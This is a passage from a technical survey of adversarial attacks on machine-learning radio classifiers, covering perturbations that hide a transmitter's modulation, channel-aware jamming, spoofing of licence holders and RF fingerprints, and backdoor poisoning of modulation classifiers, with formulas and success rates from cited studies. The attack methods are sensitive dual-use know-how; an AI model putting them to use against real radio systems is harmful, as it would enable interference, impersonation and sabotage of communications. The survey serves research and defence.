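FGSM ignores the message. Hameed and colleagues included the bit error rate (BER) in the transmitter's calculation of the perturbation and protected the message with an error-correcting code. Their simulated channel adds noise but no fading or offsets. The eavesdropper, which they call the intruder, uses 128 samples to identify which of eight modulations the transmitter is using.

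Their simplest method runs PGD on the clean signal before transmission, at a PSR of about −11.5 dB. The table shows how often the intruder recognised each modulation at an SNR of 20 dB.

| Modulation | Without perturbation | With perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| GFSK | 100% | 2% |
| CPFSK | 100% | 96.3% |
| 8PSK | 98.6% | 1.7% |
| BPSK | 100% | 76% |
| QPSK | 99.6% | 7% |
| PAM4 | 100% | 9.6% |
| 16QAM | 48% | 37.6% |
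| 64QAM | 52.6% | 37.6% |

The intruder's average accuracy falls from about 87% to 33%, but the effect varies widely by modulation. The intruder can hardly recognise QPSK and GFSK, and when it was trained at an SNR of 10 dB, both had a BER of zero at every PSR tested, from about −21 to −5.5 dB. It can still recognise CPFSK. 16QAM and 64QAM gain little because the intruder could already barely tell them apart, and their bit errors increase the most.

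Hameed and colleagues also measured how much not knowing the intruder's noise weakens the transmitter's attack. They compared their method with an idealised attack that adds the perturbation after the noise, as in direct access. Their method began to work at an SNR of about −5 dB, and below that only the idealised attack had a noticeable effect. The gap narrowed as the SNR rose, because the noise was weaker relative to the signal.

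To spare the intended receiver, the transmitter can look for the perturbation that maximises the average of

L(θ, x + δ + z₂, s) − λ·BER(x + δ + z₁)

Here s is the true modulation, z₁ is the noise at the intended receiver, z₂ is the noise at the intruder, and λ is the weight given to bit errors. The average is over many random draws of both noises.

Gradient methods can't use the BER directly, because the count of wrong bits jumps from one whole number to the next. Hameed and colleagues therefore estimate its slope by nudging the signal in 400 random directions, decoding it each time, and recording whether the errors go up or down. A second method, which doesn't use λ, removes the part of each step that would change the BER most.

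At SNRs of 12 dB or more, these methods fooled the intruder about as well as the simple one and caused considerably fewer bit errors. For 64QAM, the BER was still well above that of an unperturbed signal. The calculation is also slow, so Hameed and colleagues decoded 100 blocks together to make it manageable. A real transmitter would therefore have to hold back its data until it had all 100 blocks.

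The first experiments used an error-correcting code of rate 2/3, which sends three bits for every two bits of message. A code of rate 1/2 sends two bits for every message bit and can repair more errors, but it lowers the data rate by a quarter. With this code and a large λ, even perturbed 64QAM reached a measured BER of zero at SNRs of 16 dB and above, while the intruder recognised fewer signals than before. The transmitter can therefore conceal its modulation if it accepts either higher power use or a lower data rate.

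Training can make the intruder more resistant to these attacks. When Hameed and colleagues trained it on signals from the whole SNR range, starting with the cleanest, it recognised more than 60% of signals even under the idealised attack. Larger perturbations reduced its accuracy again, and the slower code limited the resulting bit errors.

### A jammer that knows its channel

A jammer's perturbation reaches the receiver by a different path from the wanted signal. Kim and colleagues include that path in the calculation. Write gⱼ for the gradient at sample j as a complex number, and hⱼ for the gain that the attacker's path applies to that sample. The straight-line approximation then gives

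change in loss ≈ Re Σⱼ gⱼ*·hⱼ·δⱼ

where the star reverses a number's phase and Re takes the real part. For a fixed transmission power, the sum is largest when δⱼ is proportional to hⱼ*·gⱼ. The channel then undoes the phase reversal, so each sample arrives pointing in the harmful direction. Most of the power goes into the samples that the channel passes well.

A more obvious method wastes power. It divides the desired perturbation by the channel so that the perturbation arrives in exactly the right shape. Suppose the loss is equally sensitive to two samples, and the channel passes the first at full amplitude and the second at a tenth. With a transmitted energy of 1, dividing by the channel puts nearly all the energy into the second sample and raises the loss by 0.2, whereas the first method puts nearly all of it into the first sample and raises the loss by 1.0.

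Kim and colleagues tested both methods on VT-CNN2 and RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB, with simulated fading, path loss and shadowing. Low-power perturbations designed without accounting for the channel had almost no effect. Matching the perturbation to the channel lowered accuracy considerably, while dividing it by the channel lowered accuracy much less. At most power levels, the strongest attack was an untargeted version that recalculates the gradient several times and transmits the sum of the steps.

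The attack that ignores the channel may fail partly because of the simulation, which gives each of the 128 samples its own gain. Real fading is usually slower. At 2 GHz, the channel to a car on a motorway stays roughly constant for about two milliseconds, many times the length of the recording in the timing example. If the channel is constant, an attacker who ignores it gets the phase wrong by the same angle for every sample. A random phase error is within 60 degrees a third of the time, and the attack would then keep at least half its effect. A jammer that keeps transmitting could therefore succeed occasionally without knowing the channel.

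### When the attacker has to guess

An attacker can often estimate its channel to a radio by measuring that radio's transmissions, because the echoes on a single frequency are the same in both directions. This doesn't work for a passive eavesdropper or spectrum monitor, which doesn't transmit. Kim and colleagues consider an attacker who knows only the channel's statistical distribution. The attacker draws many random channels from the distribution, designs a perturbation for each, and transmits the first principal component of those perturbations.

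The attack that used only the channel's distribution was weaker than the one that used exact channel knowledge. In the standard Rayleigh fading model, every phase is equally likely, so an attacker who knows only the distribution can estimate the channel's typical strength but can't align the perturbation with it. Kim and colleagues did not test an attacker with a good but imperfect channel estimate. By the cosine rule, a phase error of 30 degrees would reduce the first-order effect by only about 13%, so even a rough measurement could help the attacker much more than the distribution does.

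In Kim and colleagues' tests, knowing the signal mattered less to an attacker than knowing the channel. One attacker knew the exact channel but not the signal, and built a universal perturbation from 40 signals collected earlier. This perturbation outperformed every other attack with incomplete information. At high power, it also outperformed the divide-by-channel attack, which used the exact signal and channel. A jammer therefore loses less than one might expect by preparing its perturbation in advance.

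Kim and colleagues then also withheld the network's parameters from the attacker. An attacker using a substitute network of the same design, trained on different data, did about as well as the white-box attacker who knew only the channel distribution. When the substitute had one extra hidden layer, the attack did only about as well at high power as the attack that ignored the channel.

Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024), of the University of Arizona, report results more favorable to the attacker in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*. They attacked VT-CNN2 and four protocol classifiers, which identify the communication standard instead of the modulation. Three of the four were recurrent networks, which process samples in sequence, and the other was convolutional. The attacker receives signals from the same transmitter as the target receiver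 and trains its own classifier on them. Because the signals reach the attacker and the receiver by different paths, their classifiers end up with different parameters even if the network designs are identical.

Zhang and colleagues compared five levels of attacker knowledge, from complete access to the classifier and its training data to none. They report that low-power attacks still did significant damage when the attacker had little or no knowledge. The attacks also remained effective when they were not synchronized with the wanted signal at the receiver, or when the attacker transmitted only part of the time. An intermittent jammer uses less power and is harder to locate by direction finding, so this result widens the range of plausible attackers.

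The two studies agree that the attack depends on how closely the two networks match. Zhang and colleagues found that it weakened when the classifiers differed in filter sizes or number of layers, and even when they differed only in the random numbers used to start training. They also doubt that universal perturbations are as insensitive to timing as earlier papers claimed. They think a shift by whole recordings does not weaken the attack, but a shift by a fraction of a recording does. Sadeghi and Larsson's test, which left out the radio channel, had shown almost no loss from such a fractional shift. The disagreement matters because a jammer cannot control where a recording begins.

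### Several receivers and several antennas

A perturbation matched to one receiver's channel may fail at another receiver, whose channel is different. Kim and colleagues simulated two receivers with separately trained classifiers and found that an attack designed for the first had no effect on the second. To fool both receivers with one transmission, the attacker can match the gradient for each receiver to that receiver's channel, take a weighted sum of the results, and scale it to the attacker's power limit. This joint design worked better at every power level than designing two complete perturbations separately and then adding them.

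Equal weights for the two receivers worked best when both channels had the same average strength. When the second channel had twice the variance of the first, the best weights were two thirds for the first receiver and one third for the second. The attacker has to give more weight to the receiver it reaches less well, and has to know both channels. Sensors at several sites would therefore make the attacker's task harder, at least if they don't all depend on one classifier's output.

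Giving an attacker more antennas can strengthen the attack, but adding independent attackers may not. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Antennas Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers*, divided a fixed amount of power equally among several independent jammers with one antenna each, and the classifier's accuracy fell no further than with one jammer. The jammers had not coordinated their target labels, so their perturbations could push the classifier toward different labels.

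A single attacker with two antennas did much better when it sent each sample through whichever antenna had the stronger channel at that moment. Adding more antennas improved the attack further, although the benefit shrank at high power. Random noise sent the same way remained ineffective, which confirms that the perturbation's shape mattered as well as its received power.

The advantage comes from having more channels to choose from. With two independent Rayleigh channels of equal average strength, the stronger one delivers on average 1.5 times the power of either alone, a gain of 1.8 dB. In the simulation, picking the best antenna once for the whole recording helped only slightly, because each antenna's 128 gains largely average out. If the gains stayed constant during a recording, the attacker could choose an antenna once and do as well as by choosing 128 times.

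Dividing the power in proportion to channel strength gave no clear improvement over one antenna, but this comparison may be unfair. In the published algorithm for independent targets, the weights multiply amplitudes and add up to 1, so two antennas with equally strong channels would together send only half the permitted power. A version that used the full budget might have done better.

### Perturbations that are hard to subtract

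A universal perturbation never changes, so a receiver that learns it can subtract it. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* (Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues, 2021) describes how a receiver could learn the perturbation using pilots, which are known signals that the transmitter sends at agreed times. The receiver subtracts the known pilot from the signal it receives, and the remainder is an estimate of the perturbation.

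Their attack replaces the fixed pattern with a second neural network, a generator, which turns random numbers into perturbations. The generator is trained to raise the classifier's loss on many different signals, and an additional term in the training objective encourages successive perturbations to differ. Training also rotates each perturbation by a random phase to represent the unknown phase offset between attacker and transmitter, so the attack does not rely on phase synchronisation.

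Bahramali and colleagues tested the attack on signals from RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB. Without a defence, the generator did no better than one fixed universal perturbation, but its perturbations were harder to remove. When the receiver tried to subtract the perturbation, the fixed one lowered accuracy only from 69% to 67%, while the generator lowered it to 23%.

Bahramali and colleagues also attacked a communication system whose transmitter and receiver are both neural networks. A receiver that averaged its estimates over 10,000 pilots weakened the attack, which indicates that the generator's perturbations were too similar. They use the term that pushes perturbations apart to reduce this similarity. A receiver with an exact copy of the generator could remove the attack's effect, but they think a defender is unlikely to have one.

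Pilots also require the transmitter and receiver to cooperate. A spectrum monitor that listens to unknown radios has no agreed signal to subtract, so even a fixed perturbation may be hard to remove. The monitor would have to find the perturbation some other way, perhaps by recording the jammer while the wanted transmitter is silent.

### Simulated air and real radios

"Over the air" is used loosely in this literature. Flowers and colleagues use it for signals that pass through a channel model in GNU Radio, without an antenna. Kim, Hameed, Bahramali and their colleagues also ran their experiments in software, so their results are only predictions of what would happen on radio hardware.

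Each simulation also leaves out different effects. Flowers and colleagues include noise and offsets but no fading. Kim and colleagues include fading but assume that the perturbation arrives synchronized with the signal. Hameed and colleagues count bit errors on a channel with only noise, and Bahramali and colleagues model the perturbation's path as only a random phase rotation. None of the four simulates amplifier distortion. A real attacker would face all these effects together, and the losses measured separately do not show how large the combined loss would be.

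Hardware could change the result in either direction. The network that Joly, Cardoso and Gorce trained on RML2018.01A lost more than half its accuracy on real radios without any attack, so an attacker could gain very little. Training on recorded signals would recover much of that accuracy, but it would also change the network's gradients, and a perturbation designed on simulated data might then fail to fool it.

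A convincing hardware test would therefore start with a classifier that works well on the same radios when there is no attack. It would compare the perturbation with random noise of equal received power, because any interference lowers accuracy to some extent. The attacker's radio would run on its own clock, and the test would report the PSR at the receiver and the intended receiver's BER. Without these controls, a drop in accuracy could be due to ordinary jamming or to the hardware.

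## Can an attacker's signal pass for a legitimate transmitter's?

Unlike an evasion attacker, a spoofer transmits a complete signal while posing as a legitimate transmitter, and can succeed even when the classifier labels the modulation correctly. For example, a spoofer imitating a QPSK radio transmits QPSK, so "QPSK" is the correct label.

A receiver cannot tell who sent a signal from its modulation scheme alone, because the schemes are public and millions of devices share them. Anyone with a software-defined radio, which generates its waveforms in software, can transmit most of them. Even a perfectly accurate classifier that resisted every perturbation would fail to detect a competent spoofer. The receiver needs other evidence of the source, such as its location, physical traits of its hardware, or proof that it holds a secret key.

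### Imitating a licence holder

In spectrum sharing, engineers call the licence holder the primary user and the radios that borrow its band secondary users. *Deep Learning for Wireless Communications* (Erpek, O'Shea and colleagues, 2020) gives television broadcasters as an example of primary users. Secondary users must leave a channel when a primary user transmits on it, so anyone who can produce a convincing television signal can make them leave.

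This form of spoofing is called primary-user emulation. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) distinguishes selfish attackers, who want the empty channel for themselves, from malicious ones, who only want to stop others from sharing it. *Primary User Emulation Attacks* (2019) lists interference with the primary user, who holds the licence, among the consequences.

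An emulator can probably use less power than an ordinary jammer, which has to disrupt each transmission it targets. The emulator's signal only has to be detected, and secondary users must detect even weak signals to protect a distant primary user. A modulation classifier would help them ignore crude noise, but it would classify a good imitation as the primary user's signal. Pooling reports from several secondary users doesn't solve the problem either if they all truthfully report a signal that looks like the primary user's.

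Defenders have looked for traits that a copied waveform lacks. *Securing Cognitive Radio Networks against Primary User Emulation Attacks* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) combines a quick energy measurement with a database-assisted check of the transmitter's location. This works better for television masts, which stay in one place, than for licensed users who move around. *An Adaptive Primary User Emulation Attack Detection Mechanism for Cognitive Radio Networks* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses physical features that are hard to mimic, an idea taken from electronic device fingerprinting.

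### Recognising a radio by its flaws

Radio fingerprinting identifies a transmitter by small manufacturing imperfections in its hardware. An oscillator that runs ten parts per million fast shifts a 2.4 GHz carrier by 24 kHz. The circuits for I and Q may differ in gain, or their phases may not be exactly a quarter of a cycle apart. Amplifiers flatten the peaks of the wave in slightly different ways. Two radios of the same model therefore produce slightly different IQ samples even when they send the same bits with the same modulation, and a neural network can learn to tell them apart.

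The receiver never sees these flaws in isolation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On a General Theoretical Framework for Radio Frequency Fingerprint-Based Authentication*, write the observed fingerprint as

z = Φ(R(H(x) + n))

where x is the transmitted wave with its hardware flaws, H is the channel, n is noise, R is the receiver's own hardware and processing, and Φ extracts the fingerprint. A network trained on z may learn the room or the receiver instead of the transmitter, and high accuracy on one dataset doesn't rule this out.

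The receiver accepts a range of values of z for each device, because temperature, noise and echoes vary. A forger only has to make z fall inside the victim's range, packet after packet, and doesn't have to reproduce the victim's circuits. Narrowing the range keeps out more impostors but also rejects some legitimate devices.

### Replaying a recording

The simplest forgery is a replay, in which the attacker records a legitimate transmission and sends it again. The recording contains the legitimate waveform and traces of the legitimate transmitter's hardware. But the channel to the attacker has already distorted it, and the attacker's own transmitter and a second channel distort it further. Many researchers therefore consider these hardware fingerprints hard to replay. *FID* (2019) argues otherwise for systems that read the fingerprint from the same short segment of every transmission, such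 as the preamble that opens each packet, because a recording always contains the segment that the receiver checks.

*An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) tested replay attacks with laboratory radios sending Wi-Fi-style signals. The network identified four transmitters with 99.95% accuracy in training, but on recordings made later at a different location, it mislabelled 98.71% of device 4's signals as device 3's. When an attacker replayed signals recorded about two metres from the target, impersonation succeeded 95.96% of the time overall.

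That rate is hard to apply to a working system. The description of the experiment leaves unclear whether the attacker retransmitted its recordings. If they went straight into the classifier, they lacked the distortion that the attacker's transmitter would have added, which is the main reason to expect replay to fail. The classifier also had to choose one of the four legitimate devices, so it labeled every unknown transmitter as legitimate. The study tested a common remedy, rejecting signals when the network's confidence is low, and found it insufficient.

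### A generator trained against a stand-in receiver

Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Network in the Air*, simulated an attacker that learns which signals the target is likely to accept, whereas a replay attacker only resends what it recorded and cannot improve it. The target uses a neural network to decide, from four QPSK symbols, whether a signal came from the legitimate transmitter. The network rejected 7.34% of the legitimate transmitter's signals and accepted 7.86% of random signals from other transmitters.

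The attacker uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that learn by competing. The generator, at the attacker's transmitter, produces imitations. The discriminator, at a second receiver under the attacker's control, tries to distinguish them from the real thing. Let D(x) be the probability that the discriminator assigns to a received signal x being genuine. Its loss is

−E[log D(x)] − E[log(1 − D(x′))]

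where x is a genuine signal, x′ is an imitation as it arrives at that receiver, and E is an average. The discriminator tries to lower the loss and the generator tries to raise it. (The published formula gives the second term the opposite sign, which would reward the discriminator for accepting imitations.) The attacker hopes that once its own receiver can no longer tell the signals apart, the target can't either.

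The table gives the share of false signals that the target accepted when the legitimate transmitter had one antenna. The attacker's receiver always had as many antennas as the target.

| Attack | Target's antennas | Attacker with 1 antenna | With 2 | With 3 | With 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 1 | 36.2% | 47.6% | 42.8% | 45.8% |
| Replay | 4 | 33.2% | 32.2% | 32.4% | 37.4% |
| GAN | 1 | 76.2% | 88.6% | 100% | 100% |
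| GAN | 4 | 62.0% | 72.0% | 81.0% | 81.2% |

When every radio had one antenna, the GAN's signals passed as legitimate about twice as often as replayed signals and almost ten times as often as random ones. Spoofing became easier with more antennas at the attacker and harder, but still possible, with more at the target.

Spoofing is also easier than a cover attack in one way, because the attacker sends a complete signal that doesn't have to line up with anyone else's. Shi and colleagues add that defences built for small perturbations of a real signal don't readily apply, since a spoofed signal isn't a modified version of a real one.

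These success rates come entirely from simulation. The hardware tests measured only computing time, and the generator took less than a millisecond to produce a signal. The simulated transmitters sent at 1,000 times the noise power, although path loss reduced the legitimate signal's average SNR at the target to about 10 dB. The simulated channel multiplied each signal by a single random gain and phase, without the delayed echoes of a real room. The target had also never seen GAN signals in training, so the experiment did not test a defender who expected them.

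The target classifier authenticated transmitters rather than identifying modulations. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative Adversarial Network for Wireless Signal Spoofing* (Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu, 2019), explains that the classifier's decision depends on the channel, the hardware and the positions of the radios as well as on the modulation. The 76.2% is therefore a rate of false authentication, not the rate at which a modulation classifier would mislabel signals. It is also unclear whether the target recognised the device itself. The simulated hardware contributes only a phase shift, and the channel adds another. The receiver measures their sum, so the classifier may have learned the path from the transmitter as much as the transmitter itself.

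### Does the stand-in have to be close?

In the main experiment, the attacker's receiver stood 0.1 units from the target, while the legitimate transmitter was 10 units away. Shi and colleagues then moved the attacker's receiver to several positions up to 10 units from the target. The success rate varied between 60.6% and 97.8% but didn't fall steadily with distance, and at least one of the more distant positions worked better than the one beside the target.

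The attack therefore still worked after the move in this simulation, but the result weakens the explanation for its success. If the attack depended on the attacker's receiver picking up what the target picks up, the nearest position should have been among the best. The spread also suggests that a slightly different layout could easily have produced a figure much higher or lower than 76.2%.

The position of the attacker's transmitter had a clearer effect. The attack's success rate fell to 65.2% when the transmitter moved one unit after training and to 56.2% when it moved ten, both still better than replay. Retraining at the farthest position did not help (54.6%), probably because the attacker's signal arrived too weak to match the legitimate one.

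Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting*, cast more doubt on the stand-in receiver. They argue that a receiver elsewhere seldom picks up the same signal as the target when there are echoes. They simulated ten legitimate transmitters with six echo paths. When the attacker's helper compared raw IQ samples, as in the earlier GAN attack, the target classified the imitations almost at random.

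Xu and colleagues got around this by exploiting the target's own defences. Some fingerprinting systems process the signal to suppress the effects of the channel, so that a device's fingerprint stays the same wherever its signal is received. A helper who applies the same processing gets the same fingerprint as the target, even at a distance. With this change, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time in most simulated conditions.

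The attack's success rate dropped to 0.2% and 12.4% in two channels with no direct path between the radios. The processing step may explain this. It takes the logarithm of the signal's spectrum and subtracts the average over all frequencies. This removes the effect of a channel that weakens every frequency equally, but echoes weaken some frequencies more than others, and those differences remain. Legitimate devices may also be hard to recognise in such channels.

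The attack also assumes that the helper has the target's classifier and knows how it extracts fingerprints. The simulated radios differed only in the mismatch between their I and Q circuits, which makes them easier to imitate than real ones.

### Forgeries sent between real radios

The best evidence for a practical attack comes from a more recent paper, *Replicating the Signature* (Albousayri and Hamdaoui, 2026), which used 31 Bluetooth boards of the same model. The attacker has no access to the target's receiver or classifier, but records a device with its own equipment, estimates eight of the device's imperfections, and builds a new signal that carries them. Unlike a replayed recording, the forged signal can contain any message.

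Albousayri and Hamdaoui first fed the forgeries directly into a classifier trained to recognise 12 devices. More than 97% passed as the intended device, where random guessing would give about 8%. With all 31 devices, the rate fell to 39.6–50.3%, depending on the version of the attack. More devices mean more pairs with similar flaws, which also makes it harder for the classifier to recognise legitimate devices.

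The same tests exposed weaknesses in earlier methods. The attack by Xu and colleagues worked very well with full access to the target and failed without it. An ordinary PGD perturbation reached about 63% with full access, but only at a strength that gave the forged message a bit error rate (BER) of nearly 15%. A receiver that checks whether the message makes sense would probably discard it.

Albousayri and Hamdaoui then transmitted their forgeries from 1.5 and 7 metres away, including a test with a metal sheet blocking the direct path. The attacker's transmitter shifted the frequency by about 870 Hz and added other small flaws. Measuring these flaws and correcting for them in advance improved success by up to 20%, bringing it close to the direct-input results. Success fell as the SNR fell. Forgeries succeeded least often against classifiers that used the change in phase from one sample to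 the next instead of the raw IQ samples. Those classifiers were also the best at recognising legitimate devices in new conditions.

The experiment shows that an outsider with a laboratory radio can forge a fingerprint at short range. It doesn't cover long distances or devices that differ in age and temperature. As in the replay study, the classifier had to choose one of the known devices. A system that can reject unknown devices might catch some forgeries, but it would be less effective against a good forgery than against a random signal, because a good forgery resembles a known device.

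Other high success rates come from evasion attacks. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded ten devices that use LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio standard, and perturbed the recordings inside the receiver. A universal perturbation built with different devices and a different network made the classifier misidentify 81.7% of packets at a PSR of −18 dB. An attacker with full knowledge of the classifier could use PGD at −5 dB to make it attribute 98.9% of packets to one chosen device.

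Those packets still came from legitimate transmitters, and the perturbation was never transmitted over the air. The PSR is also computed from values in a processed spectrogram, a picture of how the signal's frequencies change over time, so it can't be compared directly with a PSR measured on IQ samples. The experiment shows that fingerprint classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, as modulation classifiers are, but it doesn't show that an attacker's radio can pass for a legitimate transmitter.

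### What a secret key prevents

A receiver that shares a secret key with the transmitter can authenticate a message without analyzing the waveform. The transmitter uses the key and the message to compute a short tag, which it sends with the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. If the algorithm is sound, an attacker without the key can only guess the tag. With a 32-bit tag, the length Bluetooth Low Energy uses on encrypted links, each guess has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of being right. Perfectly copying the transmitter's hardware flaws or adding antennas doesn't improve those odds.

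An authentication tag alone doesn't stop replay, because an exact copy of an old message carries a valid tag. Protocols therefore include a counter that must increase, or have the receiver send a fresh random number that the transmitter must use in its reply. An attacker can still relay messages in real time between the receiver and a distant legitimate device. The tag will be valid, and the added delay may be the only sign of the attack.

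A valid authentication tag proves only that someone with the key computed it, so an attacker who steals the key can pass for the legitimate transmitter. Authentication doesn't prevent jamming, and it doesn't protect a modulation classifier from evasion, since a receiver that relies on the classifier has to identify the modulation before it can demodulate the message and check the tag.

Supporters of fingerprinting present it as an alternative to cryptographic keys for small devices. Xu and colleagues note that it avoids key management and adds little to each transmission. Distributing and protecting keys for thousands of cheap sensors is a burden. But a copied fingerprint is harder to replace than a stolen key, because it comes from the device's hardware. After the 2026 Bluetooth results, fingerprinting looks more reasonable as an extra check on a link that already uses keys than as a substitute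 for them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that freshness checks and challenges would make fingerprints harder to forge, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how much harder.

### Where there is no key

A cooperating transmitter can specify its modulation and authenticate itself in the same message. Operators need a modulation classifier mainly for transmitters that do neither, and cryptography helps least with those.

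A spectrum monitor searching for the source of interference shares no key with an unknown or faulty radio. An eavesdropper can't ask a hostile transmitter to prove its identity, and the transmitter may want to be mistaken for someone else. Some legitimate systems also lack authentication. ADS-B, which aircraft use to broadcast their positions, sends messages without cryptographic protection, and adding it would require changing equipment in many countries.

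In spectrum sharing, a broadcaster could sign its transmissions with a private key, and secondary users could check the signature with a public one. But the broadcaster would have to change its signal for the benefit of others, and a secondary user often has to detect a broadcast that is too weak to decode. It couldn't read the signature on such a broadcast, so failing to find a signature would not prove that the channel was free.

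A radar sends out a pulse and listens for the reflection, which can't carry a cryptographic signature from the aircraft. An attacker can record the pulse and send back a delayed copy, which looks like an object farther away. Military identification systems do use cryptographic challenges, but only friendly aircraft with the right equipment and keys can answer, so a missing reply doesn't prove that an aircraft is hostile. If the radar varies its pulses unpredictably, the attacker has to receive each one before copying it, so its false echoes can't appear closer to the radar than the attacker itself.

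## Can a classifier be corrupted during training?

Unlike evasion and spoofing, poisoning changes the classifier itself, because the attacker tampers with the examples it learns from. Some poisoning makes the network less accurate, which its owner will probably notice. Other poisoning plants a backdoor, a hidden rule that does nothing until a particular signal pattern, the trigger, appears.

To plant a backdoor, the attacker chooses a target label, say 8PSK, adds the trigger to some training signals of other modulations, and labels those signals 8PSK. Training lowers the loss on every example, including the mislabeled ones, which the network can easily fit by learning to associate the trigger with 8PSK. The remaining examples still teach the network to classify ordinary signals correctly. Once the network is in use, the attacker transmits the trigger to make the network output 8PSK.

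Like a universal perturbation, a backdoor trigger works on many signals. But the attacker chooses the trigger first, and training then makes the network sensitive to it. The attacker can therefore choose a pattern that is easy to transmit, rather than having to find one to which the network is already sensitive.

### Why accuracy tests miss it

Researchers judge a backdoor by attack success rate and clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of signals with the trigger that the network gives the target label, counting only signals whose true modulation is different. Clean accuracy is the share of signals without the trigger that the network labels correctly. The attacker wants a high success rate and a clean accuracy close to that of a network trained on untouched data.

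An ordinary accuracy test can miss a backdoor because it measures performance only on inputs without the trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed in *BadNets* that a maliciously trained image network could perform as well as the best honest ones on its owner's validation samples. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, trace the problem to our inability to test a network on every possible input. To find a backdoor in a modulation classifier by trial, a tester would have to guess the trigger from all the patterns that 256 input numbers can form.

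A backdoor can even raise a classifier's test score. Owners often split one dataset into a training part and a test part. If someone poisoned the dataset before the split, some triggered signals end up in the test part with false labels, and the classifier scores points for giving the attacker's answer.

### How poison reaches the training data

*Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Davaslioglu and Sagduyu, 2019) lists several ways an attacker could corrupt a classifier: altering a public dataset, contributing corrupted data to a crowdsourced one, offering a compromised network that others use as the starting point for their own, or interfering with the hardware that runs the classifier. Public datasets are an obvious target because so many researchers train on the same two. A small phase shift in a list of IQ samples is also much harder to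 notice than a sticker on a photographed stop sign.

A classifier's owner can avoid tampered downloads by recording the training signals, but anyone within radio range can transmit during the recording. If the owner labels the recordings with the modulation that each transmitter's operator reports, a dishonest operator can supply both the trigger and a false label. If the owner runs all the transmitters and takes the labels from its own logs, an outsider can add a trigger but can't attach a false label to it.

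### From rotated samples to hidden poison

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu used a small rotation of the signal in the IQ plane as the trigger. In their main test, a network classified signals from RML2016.10a as 8PSK or 16QAM. They rotated some of the 16QAM training signals and labelled them 8PSK. With 100 poisoned signals, 10% of the total, the attack's success rate exceeded 90% at every SNR they tested. Even with 400, accuracy on clean signals stayed very close to that of an unpoisoned network. The attacker needed the training data but no knowledge of the network.

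This trigger probably would not work as well in the field. An ordinary channel also rotates the signal, and if received phases were completely random, a rotated signal would look like any other and the network could not learn the trigger. When Davaslioglu and Sagduyu randomly rotated the training data as a defence, clean accuracy at 10 dB fell from 80% to 52%. This suggests that the network relied on absolute phase, which a receiver usually can't know without help from the transmitter.

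The false labels are also fairly easy to check, because rotating a signal does not change its cumulant C₄₂ (−0.68 for 16QAM, −1 for 8PSK). Given enough clean samples, a feature-based classifier that uses C₄₂ would therefore identify a rotated 16QAM signal as 16QAM, which would not match its false label.

Huang, Liu and Wang (2023), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers*, designed poisoned training data to pass such a check. Their attacker wants a classifier to label 8PSK signals as BPSK when they contain a trigger. The attacker alters genuine BPSK signals very slightly, until a trained network's internal features for them resemble its features for triggered 8PSK signals. The altered signals are still BPSK and keep their correct label. A network trained on them learns to associate those features with BPSK. The trigger never appears in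 the training data, but adding it to an 8PSK signal later produces the same features.

In simulations on VT-CNN2, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time regardless of SNR, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The attacker knew which network the owner would fine-tune and had altered 40% of the BPSK training signals. The test also added the trigger directly to the received samples instead of passing it through its own channel.

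### Triggers made by the transmitter

In *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification* (2026, first presented at a conference in 2025), Salmi and Bogucka poison the training data before it is recorded. They argue that security monitoring may catch an attacker who opens a stored dataset, and that its owner may restore a clean copy. Their attacker instead changes the amplitude of some signals before transmission, which makes the power amplifier distort them in an unusual way. This distortion serves as the trigger and passes through a simulated fading channel into the receiver's recordings.

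The simulation used OFDM signals with 11 modulations. At an SNR of 8 dB, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time with 5% of the OFDM symbols poisoned, while the 2019 rotation attack needed 12% for the same result. Clean accuracy stayed within about 2% of that of a network trained on unpoisoned data. Amplifiers distort ordinary signals too, so this trigger stands out less than an artificial pattern.

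The attack is less physical than its name suggests, since someone still has to change the labels. The attacker activates the backdoor by transmitting an estimate of the distortion at the same time as the legitimate signal, but the simulation adds this estimate directly to the test signal. Salmi and Bogucka justify this simplification by citing the 2019 finding that fading does not affect triggers. That finding concerned a rotation of the whole signal, whereas a separately transmitted trigger arrives over its own path.

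*A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction* (2025) describes a related attack on a system that reconstructs transmitted images. The attack uses the wireless channel itself as the trigger, rather than an added signal.

### Attributions that choose the trigger's position

Most earlier attacks put the trigger at a random or arbitrary place in the signal. Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats*, choose the location using attributions, which score how much each part of the input contributed to the classifier's answer. Their attacker divides the signal into short time windows, finds the one that most influences the target label, and adds to it a weak pattern derived from typical signals of the target class. The attacker does this before transmission, so the pattern passes through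 the same simulated amplifier and fading channel as the signal.

They compared this attack with two others. For those two, they assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the network, and they applied the attacks to the received data. One, from 2023, adds weak noise at random positions, and the other, from 2024, builds its trigger from two random vectors. The table gives the success rates against a convolutional network.

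| SNR | Random positions (2023) | Random vectors (2024) | Position chosen by attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| −16 dB | 22.7% | 41.4% | 68.7% |
| −4 dB | 39.3% | 46.9% | 70.6% |
| 8 dB | 65.1% | 78.2% | 79.4% |
| 16 dB | 73.6% | 80.5% | 80.3% |

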